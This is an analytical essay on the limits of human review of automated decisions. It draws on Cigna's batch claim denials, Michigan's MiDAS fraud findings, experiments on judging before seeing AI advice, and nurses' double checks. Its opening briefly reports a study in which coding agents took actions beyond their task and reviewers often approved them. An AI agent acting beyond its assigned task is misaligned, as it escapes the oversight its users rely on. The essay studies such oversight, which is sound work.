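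Reducing the number of prompts may not be enough to make people read them carefully. In a third group in Yan's study, a model let eight safe actions through and passed the other ten to the participants, including all seven that went beyond the task. Although these participants should have refused most of the requests they saw, they blocked only 54% of the actions that went beyond the task, no better than the 60% blocked by people who had to decide on every action. Anthropic still recommends that people review an agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. For those changes, a company would do well to show reviewers what the command will affect and whether it can be undone, and to test them with deliberately planted errors.

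## Insurance denials and fraud findings signed in large numbers

Doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, could reject 50 claims for payment in a single step, whereas a developer who clicks through a coding agent's prompts at least has each command on her screen. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, published the details about Cigna with The Capitol Forum in March 2023, drawing on internal documents and interviews with former employees.

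### How Cigna's doctors denied claims in batches

Cigna calls the system PxDx, for "procedure to diagnosis". The company drew up a list of tests and treatments, with the diagnoses for which it considered each one medically necessary. After a patient had a test and the doctor's office billed for it, software compared the procedure code with the diagnosis code. Cigna automatically paid claims that matched the list and sent the others to medical directors, the doctors it employs to review claims. Former employees said that these doctors signed the denials in batches without opening patient files. One former Cigna doctor said that 50 denials took ten seconds.

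Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. A conventional denial, in which a nurse screens the claim and a doctor reviews it, could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had simply paid many cheap claims. In 2014 it considered adding a test of the nervous system to the list, and estimated that this would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million. That is about $135 per denial, less than conventional review would have cost.

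According to the documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That adds up to about 100 hours of work for all the doctors together. The table shows what longer reviews would have required, assuming that a full-time doctor works about 333 hours in two months:

| Time per denial | Hours for 300,000 denials | Full-time doctors needed |
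|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 100 | 0.3 |
| 1 minute | 5,000 | 15 |
| 6 minutes | 30,000 | 90 |
| 15 minutes | 75,000 | 225 |

Cigna disputes the 1.2-second figure, but the number of denials per doctor supports much the same conclusion. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Even if she had done nothing else in the 333 working hours of those months, she could have spent at most ten seconds on each claim. Two others denied more than 80,000 and more than 63,000, which allows at most 15 and 19 seconds per claim. The medical directors also received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared their PxDx cases. This made them accountable for speed, and accountability for speed did not reduce errors in Skitka's experiments.

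### Cigna's reply

Cigna calls the reporting a gross mischaracterisation of a simple sorting process. It says it used PxDx for only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, automatically paid 94% of the claims that went through it, and reviewed them only after patients had received care. Denials through PxDx made up less than 1% of all claims. A doctor's office could resubmit a denied claim with an updated diagnosis code and get paid automatically, and doctors in Cigna's network were not supposed to bill patients for a denied test.

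These are reasonable points about the scale of the harm, and fast automatic payment is a benefit. But we can't tell from a 94% approval rate whether the other 6% of decisions were correct. If the same rate applied in early 2022, the 300,000 denials came from about five million claims. If even a modest share of those denials were wrong, many people were affected.

In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions, Cigna says that its medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. The software had already compared the first three. A doctor who repeats this comparison can catch a faulty match, but software rarely makes that mistake. She cannot see that the treating doctor's office chose the wrong code, or that the patient's history justified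 the test, unless she opens the file. Giving her six minutes instead of one second would have helped very little if she spent them looking at the same codes.

The patient in ProPublica's main example, Nick van Terheyden, is a doctor. His own doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and a $350 blood test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay, and when he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, a doctor outside Cigna reviewed his medical record and found that the test had been necessary. The second Cigna doctor apparently had records to consult and still repeated the mistake, so missing information does not fully explain the refusals.

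### The lawsuit

Patients sued Cigna in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California in July 2023. In the court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits but let some of them pursue claims for breach of Cigna's duties to plan members and for unfair competition. The health plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors did so by approving the denials. Drozd held that the promise could not be read to let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that doctors who spend an average of 1.2 seconds on each request cannot even oversee the algorithm.

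At this stage of a lawsuit a judge has to assume that the patients' allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish how long anyone spent reviewing a claim. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) admits that it used PxDx to determine whether services were medically necessary, but denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". The label should not matter much, because a lookup table can decide a claim as finally as a neural network can.

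No court has yet decided whether the doctors' review was adequate. The *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, shows that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages and that both sides were sharing witnesses with a similar case in Connecticut. The two sides proposed giving the patients until 29 October 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of everyone affected, with the last written arguments on that request due in March 2027. The schedule then in force set the trial for November 2027.

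### What the newer rules require of the clinician

California already had a law under which only a licensed physician, or another competent health professional, could deny care as medically unnecessary. As Cigna's defence shows, such a rule is weak because a company can say that whoever signs a denial has made the decision. SB 1120, in force since January 2025, therefore specifies that the professional must consider the requesting doctor's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. It covers AI, algorithms and "other software tools", so an insurer cannot avoid it by describing its system as simple sorting.

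The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), in effect since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually before the insurer issues it. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source". The Arizona Medical Association's *Keeping Healthcare Human* (2026) presents this as a ban on using AI as the final decision-maker, but the final text does not mention AI. An earlier version would have banned AI denials outright, according to a summary from the Arizona House of Representatives (2025). Under the final text, a director who reads the software's recommendation and glances at the patient's age could argue that she did not rely "solely" on the recommendation.

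Arizona, meanwhile, made it harder to see which doctor was responsible for a denial. Another summary from the Arizona House of Representatives explains that the medical director who denied a request for prior authorisation, meaning approval before treatment, used to have to sign the written denial. ResourcePro's *Arizona Clarifies 2025 Health Insurance Denial Rules* reports that the state dropped this requirement in September 2025, although insurers must still keep internal records of who was responsible. The signature was of limited use to patients. Van Terheyden's letter was signed, but the signature didn't help him find out what the signer had read.

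Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people over 65 and some disabled people, introduced a third rule with WISeR, a six-year pilot that began in six states in January 2026. Private companies in the pilot use AI to help review requests for services that the government considers prone to waste, such as steroid injections for back pain. Doctors can seek approval in advance or have the claim reviewed before payment. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), from the agency that runs Medicare, requires a clinician to conduct a medical review and confirm that a request for approval fails Medicare's criteria before a company refuses it. The guide also lets companies refuse requests with technical errors or insufficient information, but does not repeat the clinician requirement for them, so many refusals could be exempt.

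| Rule | What the clinician must do | What would show that she did it |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | Consider the doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and her circumstances | A log of the records she opened, and reasons that refer to this patient |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Review each denial individually and use independent judgement | Her own assessment, ideally saved before she saw the software's recommendation |
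| Medicare's WISeR | Conduct a medical review and confirm that the request fails the criteria | The criterion that failed, the page of the record that she relied on, and the time she spent |

The right-hand column is a suggestion, because none of the three rules sets a minimum time or requires this evidence for every denial. WISeR comes closest, since its refusal letters must give a detailed explanation and, for claims reviewed before payment, the company must send a review log to the contractor that processes Medicare's claims. A doctor who disagrees with a refusal can also resubmit the request and ask to speak to a clinician with expertise in the condition. This could expose a careless review, although that clinician need not be the one who refused the request.

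### What the 2026 data show

Most of the new evidence comes from WISeR. EFF, a digital rights group that sued for the programme's records, points out that little is known about the AI systems the companies use. Medicare could check whether the companies employ enough clinicians without knowing how the AI works or inspecting any files. If a proper medical review takes 15 minutes, every 10,000 refusals require 2,500 hours, or about five clinicians working full time for three months. Medicare could compare this with the number of clinicians on the companies' payrolls.

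The figures published so far are hard to interpret because they don't show whether the refusals were correct. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, an article in a newsletter that campaigns against the programme, cites officials' estimate that 62% of requests in Texas were approved on the first attempt. Some of the rest may have lacked a document, and some may have been for unnecessary treatment. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) describes a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett of the pilot's first six months. Compared with other states, the use of steroid injections for back pain fell by 15.0% in the pilot states, and the use of the other targeted services fell by 19.5%. Neprash said that they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

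TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that Medicare sent at least four of the six companies requests for information or for plans to correct problems such as late responses and technical failures. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program* reports that Medicare ordered the company serving Washington state to submit a plan after missed deadlines. This pressure is understandable because patients suffer from delays. But if the companies respond by making their clinicians work faster, they will have less time for each refusal.

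The companies also have a financial reason to refuse claims, because CMS pays them for refusals unless they are overturned on resubmission or appeal. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, the agency's actuary warned that this gave them an incentive to deny as many claims as possible. Withholding payment for overturned refusals counters this incentive, but only when someone contests the refusal.

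### Why appeals are a poor measure of wrong denials

In a June 2026 letter published by the Office of Rep. Suzan DelBene (2026), several members of Congress asked Medicare for the number of requests approved and refused and the rate of appeals. These figures are sensible to ask for, but they won't give an error rate.

Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial, according to a company document that ProPublica saw. If two-thirds of those appeals succeeded, 1,000 denials would lead to 50 appeals and about 33 reversals. Even if every appeal was decided correctly, the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 3.3% to about 98%, because nobody appealed the other 950. The data therefore wouldn't support a critic's claim that 67% of the denials were wrong, or the insurer's claim that only about 3% were.

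The 67% probably overstates the error rate, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. A reversal also does not always mean the first reviewer made a mistake. The patient's doctor may have added a test result or corrected a code, so the denial may have been right given the information available at the time.

Counting only reversals will usually understate the number of errors. Someone billed a few hundred dollars may well pay rather than go through an appeal. Internal appeals can also repeat the original error, as van Terheyden's did. Many corrections never count as appeals, because Cigna invited doctors to resubmit with a new code and WISeR allows unlimited resubmissions.

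After a refusal under WISeR, a doctor can appeal only after providing the treatment anyway, submitting the claim and having Medicare deny it. If the patient gives up on the treatment, there is no claim, so even a completely unjustified refusal doesn't appear in the appeal figures. To find such errors, Medicare would need independent clinicians to review a random sample of refusals, including uncontested ones.

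### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency made most of its fraud findings without a person's signature. From October 2013 to August 2015 its software, MiDAS, compared people's claims with wage records and could decide by itself that someone had committed fraud. A federal appeals court described the process in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). MiDAS sometimes spread a person's earnings evenly over a whole quarter. If a woman earned $6,500 in January, lost her job and claimed benefits in March, this method would count $500 of pay in each of the quarter's 13 weeks, and she would appear to have hidden earnings in every week she claimed.

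The software then sent her a questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether she had intentionally given false information. If she did not reply within ten days, MiDAS found that she had committed fraud. Many people never saw the questionnaire, because it went to an online account they had stopped using when their benefits ended.

The agency demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount. Someone who had received $3,000 could owe $15,000 before interest. The agency took money from wages and tax refunds, and some people went bankrupt.

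The state later re-examined these findings. The 93% error rate that Crootof and colleagues report comes from an early review of about 22,000 findings made by software alone. By the time the agency finished in 2017, the results were as follows:

| How the agency made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share wrong | Wrong findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | about 40,200 | 85% | about 34,200 |
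| Some human involvement | about 22,600 | 44% | about 9,900 |

The two groups probably contained different kinds of cases. MiDAS could finish a case without an employee when the claimant didn't reply, so employees probably saw more cases in which someone had replied, and perhaps more with real evidence of fraud. "Some human involvement" could also mean anything from a few clicks to an investigation.

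The table also contains only findings of fraud, so it leaves out every case in which an employee looked at the evidence and cleared the claimant. The employees' catch rate, meaning the share of innocent people they cleared, depends on how many innocent people were in their cases. Suppose they received 1,000 cases and correctly confirmed every fraud. If 850 of the claimants were innocent, 44% of the findings would be wrong if the employees accused about 118 of them and cleared 732, a catch rate of 86%. If 500 were innocent, the same 44% would mean they accused about 393 and cleared 107, a catch rate of 21%. If 440 were innocent, they could have produced the 44% by approving every accusation without reading it.

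So the comparison cannot measure how much the employees helped, which may have been a lot. It shows that learning a person had been involved would have given a claimant little reason to feel reassured.

Michigan stopped letting the software make fraud findings alone in 2015 and refunded about $21 million. In July 2022 the state's highest court ruled that claimants could sue the state for damages. In October Michigan agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action, and a court gave final approval in January 2024.

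### Time, information and authority for each item

Anyone who knows how many outputs a reviewer signed can calculate an upper limit on the care she took:

**Longest possible average review = reviewer's working time ÷ number of outputs signed**

This test can show that review did not happen, but it can't confirm that it did, because a reviewer who averages ten minutes may have spent nine of them on something else. A short time doesn't always mean a poor review, either. The German radiologists in the PRAIM study spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms that the AI had tagged as normal, but they were looking at the evidence itself. A doctor can't even open and read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds. An insurer could find a sensible minimum by timing careful doctors on a sample of its own claims. If it then made everyone wait that long before signing, some would leave the screen open without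 reading the file, as developers approve repeated prompts without reading them.

More time helps reviewers only if they have information the software has not already used. For Cigna's doctors, that information was the patient's file. In Michigan, it was the claimant's own explanation, because wage records can show a discrepancy but not whether the claimant meant to deceive anyone. MiDAS treated a claimant's failure to respond as proof of intent. Employees working from the same records would have had no better evidence of intent, however long they studied them.

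The reviewer also has to be free to disagree. Cigna says that its medical directors approved a denial only if they agreed with it. But investigating one claim in a batch of 50 would take far longer than signing the whole batch, and the directors' scorecards measured speed. In Michigan's software-only cases, no employee had to agree before the finding took effect. Arizona's law now makes the medical director explicitly responsible for using her own judgement, which may make it easier for her to resist pressure to sign, though her employer still decides how many denials she gets each day. Arizona insurers already have to record which medical director was responsible for each refusal of prior authorisation. As a first check on whether review is meaningful, the state could ask them for each director's total refusals and hours worked, then calculate the number of refusals per hour.

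## Experiments in which reviewers judge before seeing the machine's answer

A medical director who sees the software's "deny" before she opens the patient's file may find it hard to use independent judgement, even though Arizona's law now requires it. One remedy is to hide the software's answer until she has recorded her own. She then sees the software's answer and, if the two differ, has to decide which to use. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing step because it makes a person work through a case before she can rely on someone else's answer.

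At the benefit agency, the caseworker would read the claim and the payroll record, enter "pay" or "refuse", and only then learn that the software had refused. The argument that this would catch more errors has three premises:

1. The caseworker's first judgement is independent of the software's answer.
2. When the software is wrong, she notices that the two answers conflict.
3. She resolves the conflict correctly.

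In a yes-or-no decision, a wrong first answer is the same as the software's wrong answer, so no conflict appears and she has no reason to think again. Her catch rate is therefore:

**Share of wrong outputs on which her first answer is right × share of those right answers that she keeps**

Some early results were encouraging, but more recent ones are less so. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Green and Chen in which people estimated the risk that defendants would miss court or be arrested again before trial. They were most accurate when they made their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's. In another experiment, by Buçinca and colleagues, people had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal, and they followed fewer wrong suggestions if they chose before seeing the machine's answer.

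### Judging without the machine's influence

Agudo and colleagues asked 150 people in Spain to read witness statements in three criminal cases and rate each defendant's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A fictitious AI system also gave a rating, and in the last case it always contradicted the statements. One group saw the AI's rating first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave a judgement of their own. The other group gave their own judgement first, then saw the AI's rating and confirmed or changed it.

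In the last case, 66% of the people who judged first gave the rating that the statements supported, compared with 37% of those who had already seen the AI's wrong rating. This strongly supports the first premise, at least in the sense that hiding a wrong answer protects people from it.

Seeing the AI's ratings first helped people when the ratings were right. In the two cases where they were, 63% of the people who had seen them got both cases right, compared with 35% of those who judged first, on their own. That difference was no longer significant in a second experiment, with 260 people, nine cases and clearer statements, but wrong ratings still made people's judgments worse. When the statements pointed to innocence and the AI suggested guilt, people who judged first put the defendant's guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 for people who had seen the AI's rating.

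### Mistakes that the person and the machine share

A reviewer can't notice a conflict if she makes the same mistake as the machine. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*. They showed 86 people pairs of photographs and asked whether both showed the same man. The AI's predictions were wrong for 7.5% of the pairs. Each participant judged some pairs without AI, some with the prediction next to the faces, and some before any prediction appeared. For these last pairs, the prediction appeared only if it contradicted the participant's answer, and the participant then answered again.

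In this design, nobody could overlook a conflict between their first answer and the AI's prediction. But on 66 of the 258 occasions when the prediction was wrong, the participant's first answer was wrong too, so no conflict appeared. That is 26%, compared with 11% when the prediction was right. Participants judged independently, in that they hadn't seen the AI's answer, but a pair that is hard for a machine is often hard for a person as well.

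The following counts come from the percentages that Kokje and colleagues report:

| | Prediction shown with the faces | Judged first, prediction shown only on conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 3,440 | 3,440 |
| Wrong predictions | 258 | 258 |
| Wrong predictions caught | 185 (72%) | 161 (62%) |
| Correct predictions wrongly overridden | 192 (6.0%) | 138 (4.3%) |
| Errors left | 265 | 235 |

People who judged first caught significantly fewer of the AI's errors, but they also made significantly fewer wrong overrides. Because most predictions were correct, they made slightly fewer errors in total, though this difference was not significant. The AI alone would have made 258 errors.

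Kokje and colleagues attribute the lower catch rate to the shared mistakes, but those can't fully explain it. Participants' first answers were right on 192 of the 258 wrong predictions, more than the 185 they caught when the prediction was visible from the start. They did worse only after seeing the prediction, when they gave up 31 right answers because it differed from theirs. Only nine face pairs had wrong predictions, so the exact figures may not mean much.

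In this experiment, having the reviewer judge first seems to have worked better as a check on the person than on the machine. The safety net in German breast screening also had the radiologist judge first, but its purpose was to catch the radiologist's mistakes, which is a different aim from having a person catch the software's errors.

Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice makes people rely less on wrong advice, but also less on correct advice. When participants saw the prediction after their own judgment had conflicted with it, they accepted 59% of correct predictions and 16% of wrong ones. When they saw it with the faces, they agreed with 94% and 28%. This comparison exaggerates the effect, because the first two figures cover only cases where participants had already disagreed with the AI. In a fairer test, 80 people had to press a key to see the prediction, which they did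 for 27% of pairs. Compared with always seeing it, having to ask made them slightly less accurate when the AI was right and somewhat more accurate when it was wrong, though the second difference was not significant.

Conflicts are harder to notice when the evidence against the machine is spread over many cases. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had physicians decide whether to give a drug to 60 fictitious patients, whom an AI system had supposedly classified as more or less sensitive to it. The labels were meaningless, and in the first experiment 70% of treated patients recovered whatever their label. The physicians learned each patient's outcome immediately but generally kept trusting the labels. A caseworker could similarly review refusals for months without realising that the software keeps confusing the date of a payment with the date of the work.

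### Which answer gives way

In the experiments on criminal cases, most of the benefit of judging first disappeared once people saw the AI's wrong rating. In the first experiment, 49 of the 74 people who judged first (66%) were right about the last case before they saw the rating, and 32 (43%) were right afterward. Among people who saw the rating first, 34% were right, which was not significantly different from 43%.

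Only ten of the 74 ended up with the AI's rating, so the other 32 chose "medium". They had probably noticed the conflict and compromised. A caseworker who must either pay or refuse can't do this, so it is hard to say how these people would have decided if forced to choose.

In the second experiment, 31% of the people who judged first and 30% of the others were right about all three cases in which the AI was wrong. These figures give no sign that judging first improved the final decision. They are lower than the share of individual cases people got right, because someone with a 68% chance of being right about each case would get all three right only 31% of the time.

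In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier testing, but it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the display of the sound also came from a different recording, as a further clue that the system was malfunctioning. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before classifying each sound. The other half classified the sound first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

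Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Because the AI was always wrong in the last block, accuracy there equals the catch rate. It was 65% for participants who saw the AI's answer first and 52% for those who judged first, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

The participants who judged first had not become worse at listening. Their first answers did not become significantly less accurate over the four blocks, and in the last three blocks were more accurate than their final answers. In the last block, the participants must have identified some abnormal hearts correctly, then changed their answers after seeing the AI's "normal".

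Given what they had been told, this was not foolish. Suppose a doctor is right about 75% of heart sounds unaided (an assumed figure) and believes that the AI is right about 96%. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that the AI is right when the two disagree is:

**(0.96 × 0.25) ÷ (0.96 × 0.25 + 0.04 × 0.75) ≈ 89%**

A reviewer who disagrees with a more accurate AI should usually give way. If the AI's real accuracy has dropped to 50%, the chance that it is right when they disagree is only 25%, and she should usually stand firm. She can tell from a disagreement that one of the two answers is wrong, but she can't tell which without a good idea of how reliable the AI currently is. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had got worse, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked directly.

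Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants doubted themselves instead of the AI. In the group that judged first, participants' confidence in their first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI, even though those answers were as good as before. Judging first may have added to the doubt, because in the last block a system that was supposed to be 96% accurate immediately contradicted each right answer. The face-matching participants, who knew that the AI made mistakes but not how often, kept 84% of their right answers when it contradicted them.

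The study gives stronger evidence that judging first didn't help than that it does harm. Each group had only 24 people, everyone did the blocks in the same order, and the group that judged first did worse in a block where the sound and the picture didn't match. Few real systems drop from 90% to 0% within 40 cases, although a gradual decline might be harder to notice.

Judging first can also make people stick to their own mistakes. In the face-matching experiment, participants kept 41% of their wrong first answers after the AI correctly disagreed. *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), a randomised trial of AI support for diagnosis, found that clinicians scored 85% when the AI gave the first opinion, 82% when it gave the second and 75% without AI. The difference between the orders was not significant overall, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, clinicians did 8.9% better when the AI went first.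 The AI alone scored 87%, so clinicians had little to gain from disagreeing with it.

### Telling doctors which advice to doubt

Two trials led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, Ayesha Ali and other researchers at Lahore University of Management Sciences show the harm that judging first is meant to prevent, and test a different remedy. In the first, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. The physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations.

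Physicians who received language-model recommendations containing errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received recommendations without errors scored 84.9%. After adjustment the difference was 14 percentage points. Half of the first group's cases contained errors, so if the other half were unaffected, these physicians lost about 28 points on the faulty ones. The trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as subtle but ones that trained doctors should be able to identify. Training in how to criticise a language model evidently wasn't enough to prevent the loss, much as warning Skitka's students about their aid wasn't enough to prevent their mistakes. The trial had no group without recommendations, so we can't tell how well these physicians would have done unaided.

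The second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw a nudge, a cue meant to change behaviour without removing any options. The nudge showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic light for each recommendation. According to Lahore University of Management Sciences' registration of the trial, the light's colour depended on three language models' average confidence in the recommendation. It was red if the average was below ChatGPT's test accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

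Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The gain could be small, but the idea is promising because the light gives a doctor a reason to doubt one recommendation more than another, which judging first doesn't. The participants in the heart-sound study had no such information.

The lights are only as reliable as the models that produce them. One of the three was GPT-5.1, from the same family as the model that gave the advice. Other models may easily spot an error that a researcher put in the advice but make the same errors that ChatGPT makes on its own. The light would then be green when the doctor most needed a warning. Nobody in the trial had to give a diagnosis before seeing the advice, so it doesn't show whether the lights would work better combined with that requirement.

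### When the reviewer can find the error unaided

Reviewers who judge first can catch at most the machine errors they would get right on their own. If caseworkers keep 84% of their right answers, as people did in the face-matching experiment, they need to judge about 60% of the wrong refusals correctly on their own to match the 50% catch rate assumed for the benefit agency.

For the refusal based on February wages, the effect of judging first depends on what the first screen shows. If it shows the payroll record with the dates of the work, a caseworker who knows the rules will probably enter "pay", and she will have a specific reason to stand by her answer when the software disagrees. If it shows only the summary line with the date of payment, she will probably enter "refuse". The agency will then have a record of two matching decisions that appear independent, although both rest on the same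 misleading line. Cigna's doctors would have had the same problem if they had judged first from the billing codes without opening the patient's file.

Judging first therefore suits errors that anyone would see by looking at the right evidence, because seeing the machine's answer first can discourage people from looking. It suits faint heart murmurs and faces that look alike less well, because the reviewer often can't tell whether she or the machine is mistaken. It also takes about as long as deciding the case without software, so the agency could do it for the 1,000 held claims but hardly for all 10,000.

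When a caseworker and the software disagree, the agency can have someone else settle it. Agudo and colleagues recommend that the person decide first, the AI give a second opinion, and an outside auditor or a committee resolve any disagreement. Whoever resolves it should ideally see the evidence and both answers without knowing which came from the software. This adds work only for claims on which the caseworker and the software disagree, but it can't help with mistakes they share.

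If the agency stored caseworkers' first answers separately from their final ones, it could see where errors get through. Caseworkers whose first answers to seeded faulty refusals are often wrong need better evidence or training, while those who change right answers to wrong ones are deferring to the machine too easily. The stored first answer is also better evidence of independent judgement than a signature, but it exposes the caseworker to more blame, since the file may show that she had the right answer and abandoned it.

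## Nurses' double checks and the value of a second signature

Before a nurse gives a child a drug, many hospitals require a second nurse to check it and sign. The practice involves no automated decision, but it is relevant because an organisation that doubts one reviewer can catch a machine's mistakes may well add another. Researchers have also studied two-person sign-off more closely on hospital wards than almost anywhere else.

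### What a second checker can add

A second checker can raise the catch rate only by finding errors that the first one missed:

**Joint catch rate = first checker's catch rate + share the first missed × second checker's catch rate on those**

Suppose two nurses each catch 60% of errors and work independently. The first catches 60 of every 100 errors, and the second catches 60% of the remaining 40, so together they catch 84%. If the second nurse catches only 10% of what the first missed, together they catch 64%. The hospital's records contain two signatures in both cases. The same arithmetic applies when two radiologists read a mammogram, or when a bank such as Citigroup has three people approve a payment.

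The second nurse may catch few of the errors the first nurse missed, even if she is good at her job. Errors that get past one competent person are often hard for the next one to catch too. She may also try less hard because a colleague has already looked. And her check may not be independent, because she already knows the first nurse's answer and may be primed to reach the same one.

### Double checks in a Sydney children's hospital

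Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies of whether nurses carry out double checks and why they skip them. In one of the most detailed, by Westbrook and colleagues, observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards of a Sydney children's hospital in 2016 as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. The observers recorded each dose, and whether and how a second nurse checked it, without seeing the child's chart. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared the notes with the charts. The study counted as an error any departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, apart from wrong timing. This broad definition helps to explain the study's high error rates.

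Hospital policy required a double check for most drugs. It also told nurses not to share details that could influence the second nurse.

| | Double check required | Double check optional |
|---|---|---|
| Doses observed | 3,563 | 1,577 |
| Independent double check | 36 (1.0%) | 7 (0.4%) |
| Primed double check | 3,296 (92.5%) | 409 (25.9%) |
| Incomplete or no double check | 231 (6.5%) | 1,161 (73.6%) |
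| Errors per 100 doses with a double check | 72 | 29 |
| Errors per 100 doses without one | 71 | 37 |

Where the hospital required a double check, doses that got one had about as many errors as doses that didn't. After adjustment, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. A modest benefit is still possible, especially since the comparison group had only 231 doses. Where the check was optional, the odds of an error were 29% lower when nurses chose to do one, a statistically significant difference.

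These results are almost entirely about primed checks. The researchers saw only 43 independent checks, too few to analyse separately, so they counted them together with the primed ones. The study is good evidence that nurses rarely check independently, even when a detailed policy requires it, but it doesn't show whether independent checks would work.

Each check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, not counting the time spent looking for her. Across the hospital this came to about 133 hours a day, or roughly 17 eight-hour shifts.

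### Which doses get a second check

When double-checking was optional, nurses in Sydney were more likely to do it if they had less than two years' experience, if the drug was not one taken by mouth, and if they were not doing something else at the same time. Inexperience and a more complicated route of administration probably make errors more likely, which would hide some of the benefit of checking. Doing only one task probably makes errors less likely, which would exaggerate the benefit. The researchers adjusted for 13 characteristics of the patients, nurses and circumstances, but they could not adjust for a nurse's feeling that a particular dose looked odd. That feeling may also explain why optional checks did better, since a nurse who asks for help because she is unsure gives her colleague a real question to answer.

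Required checks have a similar problem. Dutch nurses in one study reviewed by Zhao and colleagues said they skipped checks when the risk seemed low or when they trusted their own and their colleagues' accuracy. If nurses in Sydney did the same, the unchecked doses were the easy ones. Suppose the checked doses would have had 90 errors per 100 without a second nurse, and she prevented a fifth of them. The observers would have found 72 per 100, almost the same as for the easier doses that nobody double-checked, and the checks would have looked useless. But nurses also skip checks when they are rushed and no colleague is free. Errors are probably more common then, so skipping those checks would make double-checking look better than it is.

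*Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units for newborn babies, shows how misleading it can be to judge double checks by comparing the errors that units report. Of the 30 units where a second nurse checked the preparation of every drug, 8 reported at least five errors a year, compared with 24 of the 35 where a second nurse or, in one case, a pharmacist checked only the most dangerous drugs, and 9 of the 24 with no second check. Because units with no second check were less likely to report that many errors than units that checked only the most dangerous drugs, these figures are weak evidence that checking every drug prevents errors. The units probably differed in size, in how ill their patients were, or in how willing staff were to report mistakes.

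Random assignment avoids this problem. In one simulation, researchers assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses to single or double checking and planted errors for them to find. Seven of the 21 double-checking pairs found errors, compared with two of the 22 single-checking pairs. The result is encouraging, but the sample was small and two-thirds of the double-checking pairs still missed the errors.

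Koyama, Maddox and Li (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 studies, of which only three were of high quality. One showed fewer errors with double-checking, one showed no significant difference, and the third measured only how often nurses did the checks. They concluded that the evidence was insufficient to show that double-checking reduces errors or harm. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American safety organisation, replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*. It agreed that good studies were lacking but defended independent double checks if hospitals use them judiciously. The two positions are compatible, since double-checking may have a benefit that the studies were too weak to show. But neither gives much support to a rule like the one in Sydney,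 which covered more than two-thirds of all doses.

### How a two-signature rule produces primed checks

A second nurse took part in more than nine out of ten required checks by the Sydney nurses, but usually did not check independently. A signature doesn't record whether the second check was independent.

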